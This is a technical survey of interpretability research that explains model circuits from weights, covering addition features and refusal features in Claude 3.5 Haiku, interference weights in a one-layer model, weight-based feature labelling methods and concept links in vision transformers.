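- **Operand features**, which the researchers call "add" features, respond to one of the two numbers, for example if it ends in 9 or is close to 57.
- **Lookup-table features** respond to a combination, for example a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.
- **Sum features** respond to a property of the answer, for example that it ends in 5 or is close to 92.

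On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph has two main routes from the numbers to the answer. One gives the last digit, 5, and the other gives an approximate sum near 92, which together yield 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and kept the tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

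The lookup-table step may look unnecessary, but a feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. Let g(a) be the input from the first number and h(b) the input from the second, and suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Then g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both above the threshold. But

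[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so at least one of the totals on the right must be above the threshold too, and the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4, which is wrong. The model needs a step in between, and the lookup-table features provide it.

The findings so far could have come from attribution graphs. To get a global picture, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, or about 4.3 million pairs. They found that most of the connections made sense given the two features' grids. Operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, and these feed more precise sum features. For instance, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both promote saying a number that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents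 the complete answer until the last few layers.

The choice of domain seems to account for much of this result. The 1,000 features whose weights had earlier shown signs of widespread interference came from the same set of addition features, but most of their connections were readable within the domain.

The restriction also handles inhibition better than TWERA does. It requires each feature to be active somewhere in the domain but doesn't require both to be active on the same prompt, so it keeps a negative weight between two features that are never on together. It still drops any feature that stays off during every addition problem, even if something in the addition circuit keeps it off. The ten-prompt cut-off also excludes any feature that responds to only one problem, such as 36+59, so the table can't show whether the model has memorised some of the answers.

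This is probably the best global result from the 2025 papers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", and the virtual weights show how the heuristics build on one another. But "most connections make sense" is a weaker claim than researchers could make about the small network that adds modulo 113, where they had a formula and could delete everything else. The direct weights also leave out how attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign. And the dictionary may not be the simplest description. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, much as that small network does. Ameisen and colleagues think some of their less important features may be by-products of those circles, though others, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, don't fit that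 description.

A smaller study had already suggested that a domain of this kind makes weights readable. Dunefsky and colleagues took 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a later year. They picked the late-layer features that varied most across the prompts, then followed the fixed weights back through one attention head to the first layer's features. The strongest connections led to features for two-digit numbers, though the vocabulary has only 100 such tokens out of more than 50,000. They used the prompts only to choose the late-layer features, and found sensible sources among all the first-layer features from the weights alone. But a feature that was active in the domain was not necessarily useful. One of the 24 most variable features raised the probability of every year about equally, and including it sharply reduced the model's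 performance.

### Mistakes in labelling the addition features

The grids also gave Ameisen and colleagues a rare chance to check the usual way of labelling features, which is to read the texts that activate each feature most. They found that they had made numerous mistakes this way. For example, they took a lookup-table feature for "6 + 9" to be a sum feature for answers ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 kept following it in the texts. They had trouble distinguishing features that respond to approximate sizes at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset.

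Labeling a "6 + 9" feature as "ends in 5" puts it at the wrong stage of the computation. Anyone reading the weights with that label would see one sum feature feeding another and miss the step where the addition happens. Most domains have no grid to reveal the error. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing requests.

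### Harmful requests

Because nobody can list every harmful request, Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA again to study refusals. They started from a general "harmful request" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and followed its strongest connections backwards. The features feeding into it often represented specific kinds of harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. Many of these specific features are active on ordinary text, whereas the general ones are mostly active when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. When they followed the connections forwards, they found features for refusing.

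To check this, they made attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused and also had strong global connections to one another. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model learns from first, had very few refusal features. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from general text, and that later training connects them to a general response.

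The agreement between the global weights and the 200 graphs is some evidence for the map, because interference alone would be unlikely to produce it. But both come from the same dictionary, and features for related harms would be active together whether or not one feeds another. The map also has TWERA's gaps. It would often omit features that *suppress* the "harmful request" features, and someone studying how a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeds would most want to see those.

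### How far the addition result carries over

The model also uses the addition circuit outside the 10,000 prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 + 9" feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time should end in 5, and in a column of costs that rise by a constant amount. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the publication year by adding the volume number to 1959. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Researchers can therefore learn a connection from a domain whose prompts they can list, then find the model using it in text they would not have thought to include.

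Its role can change, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the "4 + 5" features push it towards saying 9, as they would on a plain addition problem, but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. The addition prompts contain no such expressions, so a table built from them would show the push towards 9 but miss the features' role in multiplication. The table also does not explain how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition.

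For refusals, researchers could use a large sample of harmful requests in place of a complete list, and keep only the features that are active on it. The table would be smaller and probably easier to read. But the features kept would depend on the sample, just as TWERA depends on its dataset, and a feature active only on an unusual kind of request would be missing, along with its weights. Researchers would also be labeling the features by reading examples, a method that produced wrong labels even for addition. Ameisen and colleagues count both arithmetic and harmful requests as successes, but say they mostly found global connections between features "rather difficult to understand".

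## Scoring the weights of a one-layer language model

TWERA can rank the connections of a large model, but the ranking is hard to evaluate because nobody knows which connections are useful. Finding out requires removing weights and measuring the loss, which is practical only in a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained one, wrote out all its virtual weights, and estimated how much each affects the predictions.

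### Six families of weights

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out the rescaling that most transformers apply to the residual stream, so each path through the model is an exact product of fixed matrices.

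They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP. The model's inputs are the 4,096 possible tokens and the 1,024 possible positions in the text, which makes 5,120 inputs. Six families of weights connect these inputs, the features and the logits. In this table, "token" also covers positions:

| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | how far the current token raises or lowers a candidate for the next token | 21.0 million |
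| Tokens → features | how far the current token activates a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features → logits | how far a feature raises or lowers a candidate | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → attention → logits | how far a token that a head attends to raises or lowers a candidate | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → attention → features | how far a token that a head attends to activates a feature | 83.9 million |
| Query–key | how far a pair of tokens makes a head attend from one to the other | 104.9 million |

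The three attention families need a separate table for each head, so they contain 82 per cent of the weights. There are about 331 million weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The original model needs fewer parameters because it passes everything through the same 256 dimensions.

For the query–key family, a fixed table of pairs fully determines the attention scores, because the attention heads in this model read only tokens and positions. In a deeper model, the heads would also read features from earlier layers, so such a table would not be enough.

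The rewritten model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only with an error term that makes up for the transcoder's mistakes. Turner and colleagues did not score the error term or report how large the transcoder's error is.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. On a given token of text, let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

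effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

where E is the average over the text and Var_p(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, with each candidate counted in proportion to its probability. Variance suits the purpose because adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. Its unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss.

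The formula is simpler for a weight w that affects a single logit j. If s is the activation of the source,

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.1. On that piece of text, the weight scores ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 nats. The same increase for a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000005 nats, 90,000 times less. Even a weight ten times as large would score only 0.00005 nats on that second token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the model already gives the token it promotes a very low probability.

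Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a weight is removed, the same measurement that Olah and colleagues used on their toy networks. For a weight that affects one logit, the rise on a single piece of text is

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) if it isn't

In the example where the token has a probability of 0.1, removing the weight lowers that probability to 0.039. This raises the loss by 0.935 nats when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.065 nats when it doesn't, so the weight helps on average only if the token comes next more than 6.5 per cent of the time. If the token came next 5 per cent of the time, the weight would push its probability in the right direction but too far, and would count as harmful. Whether a weight helps also depends on all the other weights.

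The two measurements require very different amounts of computation. The average in the formula for effectiveness doesn't involve w, so one pass through the text collects what is needed for all the weights into the logits. Turner and colleagues scored all 331 million weights this way or by related methods, on about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little computation for the three families that end in logits, but a lot for the others. It also needs a lot of text, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is close to zero. They therefore measured it only for selected weights and random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

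Effectiveness also accounts for inhibition, which TWERA misses when one feature switches another off completely. For each weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues calculate what the feature's activation would have been without that weight. In the invented example where a "known person" feature switches off a "can't answer" feature, the "can't answer" feature would have had an activation of 5 without the weight. They count that change of 5 and then calculate how much it would have affected the logits.

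The scores for query–key weights are rougher because the calculation treats repeated appearances of a token in a text as independent and assumes that a shift in attention doesn't switch any features on or off.

### Reading individual weights

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly.

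Within the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the predictions makes them worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top weights also promoted upper-case tokens that could plausibly follow "IN".

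This is the clearest example so far of an interference weight in a trained language model. It is convincing partly because the weight runs directly from a token to a logit and doesn't depend on the transcoder, so badly chosen features can't explain it.

Size is a poor guide to the weights from "IN" because it varies little. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest. But the effectiveness scores form a continuous range, so any cut-off between effective and ineffective weights is arbitrary.

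Ranking weights by size sometimes works well. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as "European" and "fran". The large positive weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, and most of these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones because a weight can clearly affect the output and still be wrong on average.

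One feature is strongly active on newlines in computer code, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach it through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Those weights alone therefore overstate how much the feature responds to where a token is. Across 271 texts, whenever one input rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99. Their sum was at most about 30 per cent of what the feature needs to become active.

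The newline token has only a weak positive weight to the feature. This weight and the strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as runs of spaces, are the most effective. Turner and colleagues found that attention supplies the main positive input when the context contains tokens like "public" or ");", and supplies about as much on other whitespace as on newlines. The negative weights then keep the feature off, or nearly off, on other whitespace.

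As an example with invented numbers, suppose the feature needs an input of 4 to activate and attention supplies 6 in a block of code. On a newline, the feature is active. On a run of spaces, a direct weight of −5 lowers the total to 1, so the feature stays off. A researcher who looked only for what excites this feature would not learn why it responds to newlines in particular.

### How many weights the model needs

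To see whether the pattern holds beyond these examples, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra coverage of the most and least effective ones. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but all the weights at the top were helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful one.

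That makes sense for a model trained to lower its loss, because training puts much more pressure on weights that often change the predictions than on weights that hardly ever do.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had kept out of training:

| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
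| 15% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens. Training therefore reduced the loss by 4.94 nats, and removing 85 per cent of the weights reverses about 1.4 per cent of that reduction. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more at every level of removal.

But 15 per cent of 331 million is still 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

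A better score than effectiveness might allow more pruning, so they also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, about 13 per cent had no effect, and the rest, nearly 40 per cent, were slightly harmful on average. The total helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm done by the harmful ones. Many estimates were too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of per cent of the weights were clearly helpful.

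Most of the helpful weights matter very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the best 2.43 per cent would account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and the best 13.6 per cent for 99 per cent. In the full model, that would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. At one connection per second without breaks, a person could read the first set in about three months and the second in about 17 months. That is far less than the 14 million years for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, but the one-layer model barely writes English.

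The 2.43 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. It rests on the top 189 or so weights in the sample, and nobody has built the model that would keep only the best 8 million. Building it would require calculating the helpfulness of every weight, which Turner and colleagues thought would take too much computation even for a one-layer model. Removing millions of weights together could also have effects that don't show up when removing each one alone.

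### Whether the basis is the problem

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary for reading a model's circuits globally, but not sufficient. They suspect that no other way of scoring weights would do much better than theirs, because so many weights are helpful. They think the main obstacle is the basis, meaning the set of units that the weights connect. The same model can have dense connections in one basis and sparse ones in another.

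Suppose that 1,000 tokens usually end a word, and that after any of them the model slightly promotes 1,000 tokens that begin a word. Written as connections between tokens, this rule takes a million weights. With one extra unit that means "the word is finished", it takes 2,000 weights, half into the unit and half out of it. No method of scoring the million weights would let us reduce them to 2,000 by discarding some, because each one helps a little. The networks that multiply modulo a prime are a real example, since they looked dense until someone used the right transform.

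This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. We would expect a high density of helpful weights if the basis were wrong, but equally if language were full of small regularities that no basis can compress. To tell the difference, someone has to find a better basis and score its weights. Turner and colleagues offer their measurements for this purpose. In a good basis, the vast majority of weights should be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small set to read.

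The paper acknowledges that several of its transcoder's features are polysemantic. Training a better transcoder is an obvious first step, but it would not be enough, because only about 37 per cent of the 331 million weights begin or end at a transcoder feature. The other 63 per cent connect tokens with one another or with logits, and a better transcoder would not change them. Reducing those would take better units for the tokens, such as parts of speech, or for the attention heads, which are probably polysemantic too.

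Some researchers think that the best units for an MLP are the neurons it already has. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to unrelated subjects but contributes the same thing each time. It promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

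Using neurons would remove the transcoder's error term, and in the tiny model it would cut the number of weights that involve features to a quarter, since there are 1,024 neurons and 4,096 features. The two bases may also be similar. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. But it also describes features for the word "red" that combine a few polysemantic neurons into one clear concept, so a transcoder can sometimes improve on the neurons. It is still unclear whether the *weights* between neurons would be sparse, because a neuron with a clear meaning can still have millions of small, useful connections.

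### From a tiny model to a large one

The finding most likely to hold in larger models is that interference weights exist and can be among a model's largest weights. Larger models also pass their connections through a residual stream that is much narrower than their dictionaries, and this probably causes interference in them too.

The model was still improving when Turner and colleagues stopped training it, and a fully trained one might have arranged its weights differently and produced different percentages. The model also has only one MLP, so none of the six families connects one feature to another, as the 450 trillion connections in the Haiku dictionary do. A one-layer model also can't show whether interference grows as it passes from layer to layer.

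A large dictionary should also look sparser, because most pairs of its features are rarely active together. About 87 per cent of the sampled weights in the tiny model had some effect on the loss, because its tokens and features are common enough to occur together often. In the Haiku dictionary, two unrelated features of average frequency would be active together about once in 16 billion tokens, so a test on a billion tokens would find no effect for most pairs. The dictionary would still be hard to read, because even if only 1 per cent of its weights had an effect, that would be 4.5 trillion weights.

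Evidence from neurons supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9 per cent of its normal value. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but still leave more for people to read.

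Of these measurements, sampling scales best. The 47.6 per cent figure has a sampling margin of error of about one percentage point, and a sample of the same size would give much the same margin in a model with trillions of weights. Researchers could therefore estimate what share of a large model's weights are helpful without scoring them all, although rare features would require far more text for each weight. Effectiveness is also practical for direct connections to logits, but in a deep model a feature also influences the output through many later layers, which the simple formula leaves out. Turner and colleagues say that their scores for the other families don't scale well to the largest models, and they suggest developing substitutes that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA. In their model, effectiveness gave results quite similar to those from a modified form of ERA.

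Researchers at Anthropic have tried TWERA on full-size Claude models, with modest success. Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked for features that seem alike but have different effects. Two that they found respond to the color green and promote green-related words. When they asked the model the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. TWERA explained the difference by showing that the first feature's strongest connections led to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the second's led to features for writing colors as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the numerical code for green, suppressing the second feature made the model give the code for blue instead.

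They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only slightly, to 0.446. Adding the TWERA connections instead improved it to 0.381, and using all three together gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small test, and even the best score is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

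## Explaining single features from weights alone

TWERA and effectiveness both rank connections between features. Researchers can also use the weights more modestly, to describe each feature on its own. Even the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary has only 30 million features, so describing them all and counting the number of each type is at least conceivable.

Researchers often have a language model label each feature from the texts that activate it most. This takes a lot of computation, and the label describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

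One study compared labels made from texts that activate a feature with labels made from the tokens that the feature's vector promotes. For neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the text-based labels correctly predicted what would activate the neuron in 85.6 per cent of cases, and the token-based labels in 71.2 per cent. The token-based labels were better at predicting effects on the output. In a test on SAE features from Gemma 2, a judge model used a feature's label to pick which of three sets of texts Gemma 2 had written with that feature amplified. The judge was right 56.5 per cent of the time with token-based labels and 49.2 per cent with text-based ones, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Labels that combined the two sources usually did best on both tests.

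### Four projections

Liu and Deng, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no texts or labelling model to describe a feature. They take an SAE feature's encoder vector e and decoder vector d and multiply them by matrices that the model already has:

| Projection | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder against embedding | e · (embedding of a token) | how far that token activates the feature |
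| Decoder against unembedding | d · (unembedding of a token) | how far the feature promotes that token |
| Decoder against query matrix | d W_Q | how the feature changes where a head in the next layer attends from its position |
| Decoder against key matrix | d W_K | how the feature changes the attention its position receives from a head in the next layer |

Dunefsky and colleagues used the encoder–embedding calculation to get their list of Polish surnames. Both token projections give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens may or may not have anything in common. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

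To find such features automatically, Liu and Deng check whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings, whether the model's embeddings of them point in similar directions, and whether the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They call a feature semantic if it passes all three tests. On the output side, 24.0 per cent of features pass on average in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

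In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features pass on the output side, but more than half of those in the last layer do. On the input side, a very high share of features pass in the first layers, and very few pass after the first third of the model. This suggests that Llama's early features mostly recognise input tokens and its late features mostly predict output tokens. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so both projections compare a feature with the same token vectors and give similar results.

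The figures of 24 and 26 per cent mean little by themselves because they depend on where Liu and Deng set the cut-offs. They set each cut-off at the median score in one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test and at most half can pass all three, whatever the features are like. When they loosened the cut-offs so that three-quarters of that layer passed each test, about 50 per cent of Gemma's features passed all three. When they tightened them so that only a quarter passed each test, about 10 per cent did.

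The ranking of layers by pass rate is more robust. On the output side it hardly changed across that range, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, but on the input side the correlation fell as low as 0.72. The input-side test for concentration is very lenient, because its cut-off is within 0.01 of the value that 100 equal scores would give.

Liu and Deng also asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether each feature's top five tokens shared one meaning. Its answers matched the results of their tests on about 92 per cent of features, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But they gave it only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. Agreement would probably be lower on a random sample, which would include borderline cases.

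They then checked whether semantic features affect the tokens they seem to promote. For up to 100 features per layer, they took the text on which the feature was most active, removed the feature, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of about the same length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

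This shows that later layers don't usually cancel what the feature writes. But the comparison favours the semantic feature, because Liu and Deng measured both changes on that feature's top token, in text that activated it as strongly as possible. They also matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations, so removing the control probably changed the residual stream less. The experiment tests only what a feature writes, so the finding that early Llama features detect input tokens still depends on the weights and the judge.

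### Features that steer attention

A feature can matter without promoting any recognisable token, for example by changing where the next layer attends. For every pair of features i and j, Liu and Deng calculate

score = (dᵢ W_Q) · (dⱼ W_K) / √(dimension of the head)

This score is the fixed part of the query–key terms that Kamath and colleagues use. For each query feature, they convert its scores against the whole dictionary into shares of attention that add up to one. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95 per cent of its attention. It is a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25 per cent of their attention.

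In an average layer of Gemma-2-9B, 54 per cent of features are query specialists and 6 per cent are key hubs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 10 per cent and just under 1 per cent. Llama's dictionary has twice as many features per layer, so each one has more competitors, which may explain part of the gap.

The numbers in both Gemma models rise and fall with a period of two layers. These models alternate between layers whose heads attend only to nearby text and layers whose heads attend to all of it. Llama doesn't alternate in this way, and its numbers don't show the pattern. This is some of the better evidence that the scores measure a real property of the model. In Gemma, semantic features tend to have lower attention scores than other features. In early Llama layers, features that recognise input tokens can have higher scores.

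Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more than removing a control did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs. For key hubs the range was 88 to 98 per cent, but the effects were tiny, typically changing the attention a hub received from later positions by less than 0.3 percentage points, averaged over those positions.

The simulated competition also differs from a real one. In a real one, an attention head compares positions, each holding a sum of many active features, while most of the dictionary is inactive. These projections also reach only one layer ahead, so they miss features used mainly by later heads.

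All of these claims are global, since they cover every feature in a dictionary and don't depend on a choice of prompts. But they are statistics about features, and knowing that a quarter of a model's features promote related tokens doesn't explain how features combine to produce an answer. It also wouldn't support the statements about "all features" that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, because someone who searched the token lists for words about deception could easily miss a relevant feature among the three-quarters whose lists aren't coherent.

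### WeightLens and CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to write descriptions of individual transcoder features from the weights. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers in order:

1. Project the feature's encoder onto the embedding and its decoder onto the unembedding, and keep only outliers, meaning tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.
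2. Find outliers among the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep the ones that activate the feature.

The method needs no collection of text, although its last step runs the model. To guard against interference, it assumes that only unusually large connections are meaningful. That assumption often fails, and the last step is there to catch the resulting mistakes.

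For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens still produces the right description because a layer-18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL" has an extremely strong weight to the layer-20 feature.

WeightLens checks whether a word activates a feature in isolation, and this check can discard useful connections. For example, one layer-3 feature is active on Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature in isolation, so WeightLens drops both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but doesn't reflect its main pattern.

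WeightLens found a description that passed the check for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. These features respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and many are in early layers. In Gemma and Llama, such features are least common in the middle layers, where features often respond only to specific combinations of words.

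For features that depend on context, the researchers built CircuitLens, which uses real text. It finds the earlier words that contributed to a feature's activation through attention heads and hides the rest. It groups the texts by which earlier features and heads were involved, and a language model describes each group. One layer-12 feature is active on words with no obvious connection, but the words contributing through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature seems to respond to things the text has already mentioned. Another feature is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, and its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of".

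An automated judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers report results for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and these are the averages:

| Method | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Activation-based labels for the same features | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Activation-based labels for the same features | 0.43 | 0.62 |

A description has high clarity if new texts written to fit it activate the feature, and high purity if the feature is active only on what the description covers. The tokens that WeightLens lists do activate the feature, but so do other inputs that it misses. Features that WeightLens fails to describe also tend to get poor labels from activation-based methods.

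CircuitLens beat the activation-based labels when both used the same 2.3 billion tokens of text. With about a hundredth as much text, its clarity score fell to 0.43. CircuitLens also took about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features. At that rate, 30 million features would take about 27 years on one GPU, and a larger model would take longer. All the methods were poor at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output, averaging under 0.05 on that test. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect.

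An option that takes less work is to train a model to turn directions into words. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations partway through, and trains the later layers to produce the feature's label. The model can then label new features without seeing any text that activates them. The best version agreed with existing labels for 52 to 56 per cent of features sampled from across the dictionary, compared with under 2 per cent before training. But the training and scoring labels both came from activating texts, and the researchers had filtered out the poor ones. The method can produce such labels with much less work, but agreement with existing labels doesn't show that a label is right.

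*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies a similar approach to neurons, splitting each neuron's weights into directions that each point strongly to a few tokens. In direct comparisons, descriptions built from these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activations. The splitting uses only weights, but the descriptions also draw on texts that match each direction.

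### Links between concepts in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, go beyond single features to read the connections between them. Their subject is vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained CLTs with 6,144 features per layer on several such models, including CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINO, trained on images alone; and a classifier trained on labelled images. With 12 layers, each CLT has about 2.5 billion cross-layer feature pairs, far fewer than the Haiku dictionary has.

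To reduce interference, they multiply each virtual weight V by how often its two features are active together:

edge = P(both features active) × V

This is a simpler relative of TWERA that ignores how strongly the features are active, and it has the same blind spots.

Chen and colleagues did, however, run a comparison that was missing from the "say a game name" example. For 50 classes of image, they found the ten upstream features with the strongest connections, set each to its average activation, and measured the model's accuracy:

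| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the two multiplied | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Multiplying the weights by co-activation finds more important features than either does alone, so the weights seem to add information to co-activation. The results for CLIP and the classifier are convincing. The DINO result is less convincing, because removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so DINO's 5-point difference could be noise. The experiment also removes whole features, so it doesn't test whether any particular connection is real.

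Chen and colleagues also use the weights to look for shortcuts, such as recognising an object by something that often appears near it. They search for features that have a large weight to a class's main feature but are seldom active in images of that class. In the classifier, this search linked graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds, both links that an earlier study had found by other means. But interference can also produce large weights between features that are rarely active together. Weighting by co-activation should remove some of these accidental weights, but a person still has to decide which of the remaining candidates are shortcuts.

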